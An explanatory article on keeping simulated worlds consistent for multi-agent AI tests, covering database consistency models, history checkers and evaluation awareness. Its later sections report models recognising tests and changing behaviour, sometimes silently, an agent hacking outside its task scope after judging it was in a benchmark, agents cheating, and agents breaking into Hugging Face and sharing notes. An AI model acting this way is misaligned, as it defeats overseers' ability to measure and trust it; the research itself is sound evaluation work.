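# Keeping a simulated shared world consistent across several AI agents

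## What is a simulated shared world?

A simulated shared world is an artificial workplace, market or similar setting in which several AI agents act at once. Researchers build such worlds to see how groups of agents behave before anyone trusts them with real money or customers. The agents share files, databases, mailboxes, a clock and often a budget. What each agent sees must be consistent with what the others see, or the test can't measure anything about the agents.

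Three agents might run a small trading company, for example, with one buying goods, one keeping the accounts and one managing the warehouse. They share an account of $10,000, a stock of 100 units and a set of mailboxes. When a customer orders 90 units, the buying agent looks up the stock, sees 100 and decides it doesn't need to buy anything. The warehouse agent looks up the same stock, sees 80 and writes to the buying agent to ask when the missing ten units will arrive. This message exposes the contradiction between the two stock figures.

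In a real company, something would have caused the gap. Somebody might have sold 20 units between the two lookups, or a pallet might have fallen off a forklift. In this test, nothing happened to the 20 units, and the software that stands in for the stock system simply returned two different answers.

### Agents, tools and views

A language model is a program that produces text in response to other text. An agent is a language model running in a loop, with some means of acting. To act, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to read a file, send an email or look up an item's stock. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. Each such request is a tool call. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work in parallel, describes tool calls as the only way an agent can observe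 or change anything outside its own text.

An agent's view of the world consists of everything its tools have shown it so far. Lyu and colleagues point out that once an agent reads a value, that value stays unchanged in the agent's text. If the buying agent reads a stock count of 100 at nine o'clock and somebody ships 20 units at ten, the agent will keep planning with 100 until it looks again or a message corrects it.

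*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the arrangement mathematically. The environment has a state that the agent cannot see directly. Each action may change that state and yields an observation, and the agent chooses its next action based on the full history of observations, actions and rewards. Several agents share one state, but each receives its own stream of observations. *CollabSim* (2026), a framework for experiments on how agents collaborate, builds each stream from a public update, which visibility rules filter from the shared state, and private facts such as the agent's remaining production capacity.

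Agents often have different views of a consistent world. For example, the accounts agent may never see the warehouse's mail. The world becomes inconsistent when two views contradict each other, and database theory has several exact definitions of such a contradiction.

Shared state is anything in the test world that more than one agent can read or change. For the trading company, this includes files, such as the price list, and databases, such as the stock table and the ledger. It also includes messages, since an email in the buying agent's outbox should appear with the same wording in the warehouse agent's inbox. The clock is shared too, because an agent with the wrong date can miss a deadline. Money and stock are limited, so when the buying agent spends a dollar, the balance that the accounts agent sees has to fall by a dollar. Simulated people must also be consistent. For example, a supplier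 played by a program should not promise delivery on Thursday to one agent and on Friday to another without a reason.

### What answers a tool call

An agent sees only what a tool returns, so a test can put different things behind the same tool. The most obvious choice is the real software. Lyu and colleagues ran agents against a live cluster of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Real software keeps its own records, so two agents that query it see the same records.

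Testers can also write code that imitates the software. In *AutoBuddy*, a Microsoft study, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) generated one dated record of an organisation's staff, projects, transactions and events over six months. From this record, their program produces the mail, chat, calendar and files that a given employee would have on a given day. The record serves as a world-state store, the single version of events that the test treats as true, and the program is a renderer, which turns that record into one agent's view. A language model wrote the organisation's documents, but the generator linked each document that a task relied on to the exact data underneath, and rejected the whole build if a link was missing.

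The remaining choice is to let a second language model make up the answers. *OccuBench* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, does this. The simulating model gets rules, a list of tools, a starting state and notes on how the state behaves, for example that the remaining inventory falls after each booking. From then on, the state exists only in the model's context window, the text it can take into account. Nobody has to program an inventory system, so new worlds take less work to create.

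OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives other reasons to simulate tools. The company used 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents to preview a newer model. One session can depend on hundreds of tool calls and on network responses that nobody can reproduce, and running an untried model against live systems could be dangerous, so OpenAI had another model simulate the tools. To keep the responses realistic, it gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of recorded calls and responses, and read-only access to some outside sources.

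Without that kind of support, models that simulate a world are unreliable at tracking its state. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of error: models invent changes that should not happen, contradict themselves within a single response, and silently lose earlier changes. The seven models in the study almost always left the state alone when a tool call required no change. When one or two things had to change, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the right new state 22% of the time, and with seven to twelve changes, 4% of the time. This is a harsh measure, since the entire state had to match exactly and the models ran without extended reasoning. But a stock figure is either right or wrong, and a booking that affects the stock, the ledger and the order book already requires three changes.

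The risk grows if each agent has its own simulating model. The buying agent's model and the warehouse agent's model then share only the description they started from, so the two agents may see different stock.

### Why a group is harder to satisfy than one agent

A lone agent can check the world only against earlier results in its text and what it learned in training about how companies work. Suppose the buying agent is the only agent in the test, and it reads a stock count of 100 in the morning and 80 in the afternoon. It may well assume that the warehouse shipped 20 units, and there is no other agent to contradict it. The simulator can then adopt that assumption. Many details can stay undecided in this way, including whether a warehouse exists, until the agent asks about them.

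If the same test includes a warehouse agent, that agent can check the assumption against its complete record of shipments, which shows none. Each added agent brings another such record, and the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of agents: three agents form three pairs, and ten form 45. Worse, the simulator can no longer fix a mistake by improvising, because an explanation that fits one agent's past may contradict another's.

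Much of the existing work grew up around single agents. Li and colleagues compared current environments and concluded that they suit multi-agent settings poorly.

### Spoiled measurements

Inconsistency does two kinds of harm. One is that agents fail or quarrel because of false information, so the test measures its own defects.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) reports a small fault of this sort. Its simulated company has five agents, four acting for the members of a team and one for the manager, with a shared chat workspace, calendars and a task board. One experiment tested whether an agent would use a convenient appointment as an excuse. An employee, Alice, privately wants to avoid working with a colleague, Bob. Bob's only free hour is four o'clock, and somebody else has asked Alice for help at that time, so her agent could cite the clash. But the calendar tool returned an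 empty day whenever a query began and ended on the same date. Bob's agent then took the whole day to be free and proposed another hour, which removed the clash. Taraz and colleagues dropped the 8 affected runs out of 140, because Alice's agent would have seemed to decline an excuse it never had.

The quarrels are harder to count. In 82 other runs of the same company, a judging model found 187 points at which an agent concluded or suspected that another agent was being untruthful. The most common suspicion, with 95 cases, was that a colleague had misrepresented the record. The judge did not check whether these suspicions were correct, and many agents in this experiment did mislead each other. Even so, the count suggests that when a colleague's account does not match their own, agents first suspect the colleague of misrepresenting the record. The buying agent could easily accuse the warehouse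 agent of inventing a shortage, and a researcher studying trust would then be measuring the effects of a bug in the simulation.

Grading has the same weakness. Taraz and colleagues identify false claims by comparing what an agent said with what it had read. One agent said the task board showed Alice on two tasks, a minute after reading a board that showed her on only one. With a single board, the agent clearly made this up, but if two versions of the board were in circulation, the same statement could be an honest report.

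A world that starts out consistent can also stop matching the answer key as work proceeds. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, one agent carries out an employee's tasks one after another in the same workspace, and an early task sometimes changes the records that a later one starts from. In each run, they excluded up to seven of the 120 tasks for this reason, but only tasks the agent had failed, so the correction can only raise a score. The effect is probably small here, but it would be larger if several agents worked on the same records all day.

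### Recognising the test

The other harm is that a contradiction can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates awareness that a model expresses in its output or written reasoning from awareness that appears only in its internal workings. Any observation that is more likely in a test than in deployment, or the reverse, is a cue. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour among the cues that models get better at spotting as they improve. The trading company's stock figures, 100 and 80, are a joint cue because they contradict each other, though neither looks odd alone.

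Testers care because a model that recognises a test may not act as it would when the stakes are real. It could behave better than usual or do worse on purpose. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports the AI company Anthropic's concern that a model might hide a dangerous ability to reach deployment or escape closer monitoring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

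AI models often recognize that a situation is simulated. Anthropic examined internal readouts from audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema objects that the company said little about how the choices changed, or by how much.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six succeeded less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was about improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them substantially if it was wrong. This matters for shared worlds because agents may try to guess the purpose of an unexplained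 contradiction. If they find 20 units missing, they might decide that somebody is testing their honesty, when the tester only wanted to see how they reorder stock.

Either harm can occur without the other. If the warehouse agent accepts its figure of 80 and turns the customer away, the result is wrong even though no agent suspects anything. The agents might instead agree on the right figure but conclude from the episode that the company is fake. The sale may then go through, but the test still provides little evidence about how they would behave in a real company.

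### How much should the views agree?

A simulated shared world should contain some contradictions, because real workplaces are full of stale and conflicting records. A simulated warehouse whose records always matched its shelves would be a little unrealistic. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (2025) reviews one study that found widespread inaccuracies in retail stock records, and another that found that radio tags on the goods reduced negative discrepancies by only about 13%.

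Real software also gives agents inconsistent views. In a case that Lyu and colleagues measured on their live cluster, one agent had to repair every program running a faulty version, while another had to set up a trial copy of one of those programs. The second agent read the version before the repair and built its copy on the faulty one. The first agent had listed the programs to repair before the copy existed, so it left the copy alone. Both agents reported success, but the faulty copy stayed in place, ready to receive live traffic. Neither agent had reasoned badly, and the software had no bug. On ten tasks where agents competed for the same state, agents without coordination passed only 13% of trials. A simulator that removed such conflicts would make the agents look far more reliable than they are.

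Models sometimes mistake real conversations for tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and evaluations, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all of the traditional test material. Models can also make this mistake when the stakes are high. Taraz and colleagues cite a UK government incident report on agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people on the real internet.

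A simulated world should therefore aim for the same amount and kinds of disagreement as deployment. In a real company, a wrong stock figure comes from a late update, a miscount or a theft, and someone who investigates may find out which. A tester who wants the warehouse to be 20 units short should record the cause, such as a broken pallet, along with the shortage, so that the warehouse agent can find the pallet and the accounts agent can write off its cost.

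## What does it mean for several agents' views to agree?

Several views agree if at least one possible history of the world would have produced all of them. The buying agent's count of 100 units and the warehouse agent's count of 80 agree if somebody could have shipped 20 units between the two lookups. They contradict each other if the shipping records rule that out.

Database researchers use the same idea to test systems whose insides they can't see. In *Elle*, Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020) call everything a database's users saw an "observation". An "interpretation" is any history that could have led to that observation, where a history lists every agent's reads and writes, with their results and times. Views agree when they share at least one interpretation.

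A consistency model M is a rule that determines which histories a shared store may produce. Let V₁ to Vₙ be the views of n agents, and let H|i be the part of a history H that agent i carried out. The views agree under M if M permits some history H with H|i = Vᵢ for every agent i. H can also contain actions by outsiders, such as a simulated forklift driver who drops a pallet.

Agents' views can agree and still be wrong. If two agents both read a stock count of 100 after somebody has shipped 20 of those units, their views agree, but both are out of date.

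### Rules for a single file

Suppose the agents share one file that holds only the stock count, which starts at 100. How much they can disagree about the count depends on the consistency model.

In *Linearizability* (1990), Herlihy and Wing proposed a strict rule of the same name. Every operation must appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. Say the warehouse agent starts changing a value from 100 to 80 at 10:00 and gets its confirmation at 10:02. If the buying agent's read runs from 10:01 to 10:03, it may return either 100 or 80, because the write could have taken effect before or after it. A read that starts at 10:05 has to return 80.

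Sequential consistency, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published in 1979, requires the results to match some order in which the operations ran one at a time, with each agent's own operations kept in sequence. Operations by different agents don't have to follow clock order. If the buying agent reads 100 at 10:05, the history is not linearizable, but it is sequentially consistent because the results fit an order in which the read comes before the write.

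*The Complexity of Sequential Consistency* describes a sequentially consistent memory as one that the processors using it cannot distinguish from a memory that handles one read or write at a time. AI agents may be better able than processors to tell the two apart, because their tool results often carry timestamps. If the two agents compare timestamps, they can work out that the 100 was at least three minutes old.

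Causal consistency is weaker still. *On Verifying Causal Consistency* (Bouajjani, Enea and colleagues, 2016) explains that if one operation could have influenced another, every agent must see them in that order. Agents may see operations that had no influence on each other in different orders. Suppose there are 100 units in stock. Ten arrive and the buying agent writes 110, while 20 leave and the warehouse agent writes 80. The buying agent then reads 80, as if the warehouse agent's write came last, while the warehouse agent reads 110, as if the buying agent's did. No single order fits both reads, so sequential consistency fails, but causal consistency holds because neither agent had seen the other's write when it made its own.

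Under causal consistency, if one agent's write builds on another's, every agent must see the two writes in that order. Suppose the buying agent writes a stock count of 90, and the warehouse agent reads it, recounts the shelves and writes 80. If the accounts agent reads 80 and later 90, causal consistency has been violated, because the 80 was a correction of the 90.

Eventual consistency suits systems that keep several copies of the data on different servers and pass updates along when convenient. *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data* (Terry, Demers and colleagues, 1994) describes its two requirements: every write must eventually reach every server, and all servers must apply writes in the same order wherever the order matters. Even when both are met, the accounts agent could read 80, then 90, then 80 again. An outdated read in a finished test can't prove a violation,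 because the missing update might still have been on its way.

The table shows how the four rules treat these histories, assuming that all copies of the file match in the end.

| What happened to the stock file | Linearizable | Sequential | Causal | Eventual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse agent writes 80; afterwards, buying agent reads 100 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Buying agent writes 110 and warehouse agent writes 80; then buying agent reads 80 and warehouse agent reads 110 | no | no | yes | yes |
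| Buying agent writes 90; warehouse agent reads 90 and writes 80; accounts agent reads 80, then 90 | no | no | no | yes |

Eventual consistency alone annoys users. Terry and colleagues describe users of Grapevine, an early eventually consistent system, who changed their password and then got an error when they typed the new one, because the login had reached a server that still had the old one. The researchers proposed four session guarantees, which an application can request separately. A session is the sequence of reads and writes that one application makes, so here each agent has its own session.

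With "read your writes", the warehouse agent cannot write 80 and then read the old 100, though it may read a newer figure from another agent. With "monotonic reads", the buying agent cannot read 80 and later read the older 100. The other two guarantees concern the order of writes. If the buying agent reads 80, orders 50 units and writes 130, "writes follow reads" makes every server apply the 80 before the 130. If the warehouse agent writes 90 and then 80, "monotonic writes" makes every server apply them in that order.

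### Messages between agents

Suppose the warehouse agent writes 80 to the file and then emails the buying agent that the count is now 80. After getting the email, the buying agent opens the file and reads 100. The outdated 100 is a joint cue, since neither agent would have noticed a problem without the email.

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) describes a version of this with people. Somebody enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a request on a different computer. The system may put the friend's request first, because it has no record of the phone call. Lamport suggested two remedies. The caller can tell the friend the timestamp of the first request, so that the friend can ask for a later one, or the computers can keep their clocks synchronised closely enough to prevent the problem. A simulator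 could use the first remedy by attaching the file's version number to the email, hidden from the agents, and never showing the recipient an older version of the file.

Linearizability rules out the faulty read whatever the agents say to each other, because the write ended before the read began. Sequential and causal consistency rule it out only if they cover the mailbox as well as the file. The warehouse agent wrote to the file before it sent the email, and the buying agent received the email before it read the file, so the write has to come before the read. If these models cover only the file, the email doesn't affect the order, and the read can return 100.

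Eventual consistency allows the 100 in either case. Session guarantees can help if the file and the email are in the same replicated database. Under monotonic writes, any server that has the email already has the 80. Monotonic reads then prevent the buying agent from returning to a server without the email.

In a test, though, files and mail often come from separate programs, and each may pass a check on its own. The file passes for sequential consistency because the read can be ordered first, and the mailbox passes because the email was sent before it arrived, but the two fail when checked together. Herlihy and Wing proved that if every shared object is linearizable, the whole system is too. They also used an example with two queues to show that this doesn't hold for sequential consistency. A test builder can therefore check files, mail and ledger separately if each has to be linearizable,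 but has to check them together under the weaker rules.

### Checking a history by machine

To check a run, the tester logs which agent made each operation, what it read or wrote, and when it started and ended. A program then looks for a valid order of the operations. For sequential consistency, it can try every way of merging the agents' operations that keeps each agent's own sequence, and test whether each read returns the latest value written. The run passes if at least one merged order meets this test. But even three agents with ten operations each allow about 5.5 trillion merged orders to try.

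Cleverer methods skip most of these, but none is known to be fast on every history. Gibbons and Korach studied the problem for sequential consistency and linearizability in *Testing shared memories* (1997). Both versions are NP-complete, so they belong to a large family of problems with no known method that stays fast as the input grows. Cantin, Lipasti and Smith later showed in *The Complexity of Verifying Memory Coherence and Consistency* that the problem is this hard even with a single shared item, three operations per process, and no value written more than twice.

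The situation is better than this suggests for tests with AI agents, partly because they usually involve few agents. Cantin and colleagues give a bound of roughly k × nᵏ steps for k processes and n operations on one item. For 300 operations, that is 81 million steps with three agents, which a laptop can manage, and about 6 × 10²⁵ with ten.

The tester also owns the world-state store, so they can have it log the order in which it applies writes. Someone testing a commercial database from outside has to guess that order. With the log, the number of steps needed to check a single item's consistency grows only with the square of the number of operations, however many agents there are.

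Checking is also easier when no value is written twice, because each read can then have come from only one write. If two agents both write 80, a later read of 80 could have come from either, and the program may have to try both. Lee and Mathur (2024), in *Efficient Decrease-and-Conquer Linearizability Monitoring*, note that with unique values, Gibbons and Korach's method can check n operations on a simple read-write item in time proportional to n log n. Their tool, LinP, handles queues, stacks and sets under a similar condition, and checks a million operations in less than a second.

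Stock counts can repeat, so a count alone doesn't always identify the write that produced it. Biswas and Enea (2019), in *On the Complexity of Checking Transactional Consistency*, suggest tagging each value with the name of the client that wrote it and a running number, so an 80 might become "80, warehouse, 7". In a test with AI agents, these tags should go in the log rather than the file, where an agent could recognize them as part of a test.

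Business software often groups several operations into a transaction that should take effect as a unit. A history is serializable if its results match some order in which whole transactions ran one after another. This property is usually the one that matters when two agents spend from the same account at once. Checking serializability is NP-complete, even when every write has a unique value. Biswas and Enea showed that the check takes polynomial time if the number of sessions is fixed, and that checking causal consistency takes polynomial time for any number of sessions.

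Jepsen, the best-known tester of real databases, runs random transactions against a database, introduces random faults and looks for violations in the resulting history. Biswas and Enea credit it with finding a remarkably large number of subtle problems in production systems. Kingsbury, who works at Jepsen, once tried to check serializability with general-purpose solvers, but they worked poorly beyond about a hundred transactions.

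Elle, the checker that Kingsbury and Alvaro built, avoids the search. It replaces ordinary values with lists, and each write adds a unique entry to the end of a list. A single read then shows the order of all earlier writes to that list. If a list reads 1, 2, 3, the 1 was added first, then the 2, then the 3. Elle uses these reads to work out which transactions must have come before others. A transaction that wrote an entry comes before any transaction that read it, and before the one that wrote the next entry. A transaction that read the list without a certain entry comes before the one that added that entry.

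Elle then searches for loops, in time proportional to the number of transactions and links. A loop means no valid order exists, because a transaction would have to come before itself. Kingsbury and Alvaro proved that any loop Elle finds appears in every interpretation of what the users saw, except those with a cruder fault, such as a read of a cancelled write. Elle can still miss violations, for instance if nobody reads the entry that would expose one.

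### One check by hand

Suppose the trading company keeps two lists, a stock log and a ledger, and both start empty. The agents carry out three transactions:

- The warehouse agent ships 20 units. It adds the shipment to the stock log and the invoice to the ledger.
- The accounts agent reads both lists. It finds the shipment in the stock log and nothing in the ledger.
- The buying agent reads the ledger and finds the invoice.

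The accounts agent saw the shipment, so the warehouse agent's transaction must have come before the accounts agent's. The buying agent's read shows that the invoice was the first entry in the ledger. But the accounts agent found the ledger empty, so its transaction must have come before the warehouse agent's. Each transaction would have to precede the other, so the history isn't serializable.

Searching the six possible orders of the three transactions gives the same answer, since all six fail. In three of them, the accounts agent looks before the shipment and should have found the stock log empty. In the other three, it looks after it and should have found the invoice.

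Now suppose the company's software records the shipment and sends the invoice to the ledger a moment later, without a transaction. The accounts agent could have read both lists between those two steps, which would explain every result and even make the history linearizable. The agents saw the same things in both cases, so a tester cannot judge whether their views agree without knowing how the real software behaves.

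### Which rule should a test use?

A test should use the consistency model that the deployed system offers. The strictest model would remove the conflicts that cause agents to make mistakes in real software, although it is easy to explain and rules out embarrassing contradictions.

A simulated store that is stricter than the deployed one can also be a cue that the world is simulated, though a weaker cue than a store that is looser. If the deployed system is linearizable, agents can tell from a single outdated read that something is wrong. If the deployed system is only eventually consistent, an up-to-date answer is always permitted, so the agents would need many reads to notice that outdated ones never occur. Suppose that in deployment, 2% of reads shortly after a write return the old value, independently of each other. A run of 200 such reads without an outdated one would then have a probability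 of 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. In the strict simulation, such a run is certain, so observing one is evidence of about 57 to 1 that the world is simulated. This hardly matters for a short test, and a builder who is unsure should choose the stricter model. In a simulation that runs for weeks, outdated reads should occur about as often as in the real system.

The documentation won't always show which consistency model a database provides. Biswas and Enea found violations in all three databases they tested. CockroachDB claimed to be serializable, AntidoteDB claimed causal consistency, and Galera's documentation contradicted itself about what it offered. It is safer to record histories from the deployed system and run the same checker on them. This also shows how often outdated reads occur, which a consistency model doesn't specify.

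If the agents share a memory of notes and plans, it may have no stated consistency model. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026) reported that nobody had formally defined consistency for such memory. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (June 2026) offered a formal model, with a catalogue of faults and a detector for them, but the model doesn't directly match any one deployed framework. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), when nothing governs a shared memory, writes from different agents can combine into a state that none of them intended. The best way to reproduce such a memory in a test is probably to run the actual memory software.

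## Do agents notice inconsistencies and compare notes?

Single agents notice faults in simulated worlds, and newer models seem to notice more of them. Agents that can talk to each other also share what they learn about a test. There is much less evidence on whether a group recognises a simulation sooner than a lone agent.

### Faults that single agents notice

In a December 2026 post, OpenAI reported that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a session is simulated, even when it replays real work, and that newer models are better at spotting them. The post doesn't specify how often this happens or which inconsistencies models catch. Similarly, according to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

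Training may explain part of the trend. Models learn many skills by trial and error while a program or another model grades their attempts, so thinking about the grader can help them get higher grades. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) followed the model o3 through this kind of training and measured how often it said it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The rate during alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. It stayed at zero during hard engineering tests.

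A reconstruction of a real incident shows how a single fault can lead to this conclusion. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, built a simplified version of parts of the incident and ran several publicly available models in it. One of their tasks asks an agent to fill in missing blood test results from files on Google Drive, which is impossible because the agent has no internet access.

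In one run, the model GLM 5.2 couldn't get the files it needed because its proxy, a program that fetches files for an agent, was broken. The model reasoned that the proxy would have returned the files in a working test environment, and decided that it was in a benchmark. It then considered whether the benchmark might measure if it would use the proxy correctly, give up or make up the data. Proxies break in real companies too, and an employee would probably report the problem and wait. According to Slocum and colleagues, the agent's conclusion instead motivated it to try creative hacks outside the scope of its task.

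This was one run, but agents in the reconstruction often said they might be in a test or a made-up task. Slocum and colleagues still doubt that such beliefs explain most of the misbehaviour, because nearly all agents tried to cheat on some of the tasks.

An agent that looks for signs of a test can find out a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and asked it to learn what it could about how and why it was there. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute from network settings and security certificates, worked out an employee's full name from a username, and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research from a list of over a thousand model names. The agent inferred that it was in an evaluation from these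 findings and what it already knew about the institute's work.

The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. Removing more detail may not help, since AISI points out that an empty environment can also suggest a test. The agent was instructed to investigate, so the experiment can't show how often agents would look on their own. It does show that consistent stock figures aren't enough to hide a test, because if the trading company's mail server settings contain the name of a testing institute, one curious agent can find it without communicating with other agents.

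Models also overlook obvious signs that their surroundings are simulated, or at least don't mention them. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, shows them camera images that are visibly not photographs, but the models rarely remarked on this. In runs with a hazardous task and readable reasoning, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected an evaluation 19% of the time when it answered once and 6% of the time when it controlled the robot step by step. Most of the runs that showed suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

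The broken proxy may have attracted more attention because it stopped the agent from doing its job, while a robot can pour a liquid just as well in a cartoonish kitchen. Schoen and Nitishinskaya similarly found that what was at stake made a difference. In one of their tests, o3 learned that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would block its deployment, and its reasoning about the evaluation increased over the course of training. In a second version, o3 again learned that it was in an evaluation, but a low score would block deployment, and its reasoning about the evaluation did not increase.

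If this explanation is right, agents are most likely to look into a contradiction between two stock figures when a decision depends on it. If the figures are 100 and 80 units, the trading company can fill an order for 90 only if the higher one is correct, so somebody will probably look into the difference. Either figure is enough to fill an order for 50, so the agents might never mention the contradiction.

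### What agents think the test is for

Once an agent suspects a test, its behaviour may depend on what it believes the test measures. In the comparison described earlier, Hsu and Arnesen looked at whether six models respected warnings they met during long tasks, both in tests and in real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use, depending on the model.

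The models wrote in their reasoning that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

The models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall. Their success rate was 61.3% when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a file or web page to take control of an agent. An agent that expects one may ignore a genuine warning because the warning also arrives as text in a tool result.

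A confusing case could lead to both a wrong guess and a failure, so these success rates alone can't prove that the wrong guesses caused the failures. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, in which they told models the right or the wrong purpose, makes a causal effect more likely. They also found the largest gaps between test and real use in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. But they matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them.

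*HarvestBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in a game that measures whether models will give something up to avoid running over animals. When the researchers told two Anthropic models that the game counted animal deaths, both killed fewer than 1% of the animals. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation did not change Claude Haiku 4.5's kill rate, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 19% to 10%. Knowing only that they are being tested can therefore change what some models do, although Hsu and Arnesen saw no significant effect of this kind.

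A model's reasoning about the purpose of an evaluation can change partway through. In one *SayDo* episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse to pour a liquid. It then decided that pouring was probably the expected behaviour, and poured. All three open-weight models in that benchmark (models that anyone can download) were unsafe less often in episodes where they suspected an evaluation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of episodes with suspicion and 39% of those without.

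In the reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident, agents most often guessed that they were being tested on whether they would make up data for an impossible task. In 47 of 64 runs of the blood test task, GLM 5.2 expressed concern about fabricating data. It expressed reservations about hacking in only two runs, and went ahead with it both times. Its guess about the test may have made it more alert to fabrication and less alert to hacking, or it might simply object more to fabrication.

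Two agents in a shared world may interpret the same contradiction differently. If the warehouse agent thinks the 20 missing units are a test of honesty, it may report the shortage at once and in detail. The buying agent might think they are a test of persistence, and keep trying to fill the order when it should have told the customer about the problem. Both agents would have noticed the fault, but their behaviour would change in opposite directions, and averaging their results could hide both changes from the tester.

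### Suspicion in real use

Agents sometimes suspect they are being tested when they are doing real work. Hsu and Arnesen found rates of 4.6% to 23.5%, but they chose situations that resembled the test, so these rates probably overstate how common the suspicion is in everyday use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya searched a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations that were not selected for that resemblance. They looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, and reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of the conversations.

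The two studies used different models and definitions, so the gap between their figures has no single explanation. Part of it may arise because warnings and obstacles make agents wonder whether they are being tested, wherever they occur. Real companies also have broken proxies, missing files and colleagues who change a spreadsheet without telling anyone. If these problems also raise suspicion in deployment, an agent that voices doubts in a simulated company hasn't necessarily found a flaw in the simulation. The tester needs to know how often the same model voices doubts about a real company with the same problems.

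Counting how often models say they are being tested also misses the cases where they recognise a test without saying so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 forum post, reports that researchers examined the internal workings of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace in its written reasoning. Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

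Schoen and Nitishinskaya had the same problem with o3. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9% late in its capabilities training to 2.7% in the released version, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

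Silence is therefore weak evidence that the agents found nothing wrong with the shared world. The warehouse agent might notice that its count contradicts the buying agent's, conclude that the company is fake, and carry on without mentioning it. Its emails would look the same as if it had never noticed.

### What groups do with what they find

Taraz and colleagues built a simulated company in which all five participants are live models. They often saw agents state in their reasoning that they were in a test. But each agent's reasoning is private, so the others see such a statement only if the agent puts it in a message. The five agents in a run also use the same model and react to each other, so the researchers don't treat them as independent samples. For example, if all five become suspicious, they may all have reacted to the same odd message.

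Agents in that company often suspected each other of misrepresenting the record. An agent that blames a colleague has noticed a contradiction but hasn't traced it to the simulation. Talking can then mislead the group, because the colleague's honest report looks like a lie.

Slocum and colleagues report that, in rare cases, GLM 5.3 posted warnings to other agents that parts of its environment seemed simulated. In another run, GLM 5.2 left a note saying that a network service it had tested was a stub, a stand-in that does nothing. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such exchanges could build up a shared memory and make each agent more aware of the simulation. Their experiment couldn't test this because a script played the other agents, so there was no live model to read the warnings, check them or pass them on.

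Agents varied widely in how readily they dealt with other agents. In the task where agents could leave notes for each other, GLM 5.2 reasoned about the others in only 2% of cases, even after seeing obvious signs of them, while GLM 5.3 did so in 92%. In another task, Slocum and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent that its training had taught it to collaborate effectively, and it asked for help much more often. A test that seems safe with one model may therefore let far more information pass between agents with the next, especially if developers train more models to work in teams.

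The original incident is the largest known case of agents comparing notes about a test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant each to work alone, but they all used the same internal software repository, and some noticed traces of others there. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and an outside researcher to OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes the incident from message records and about 1,300 transcripts.

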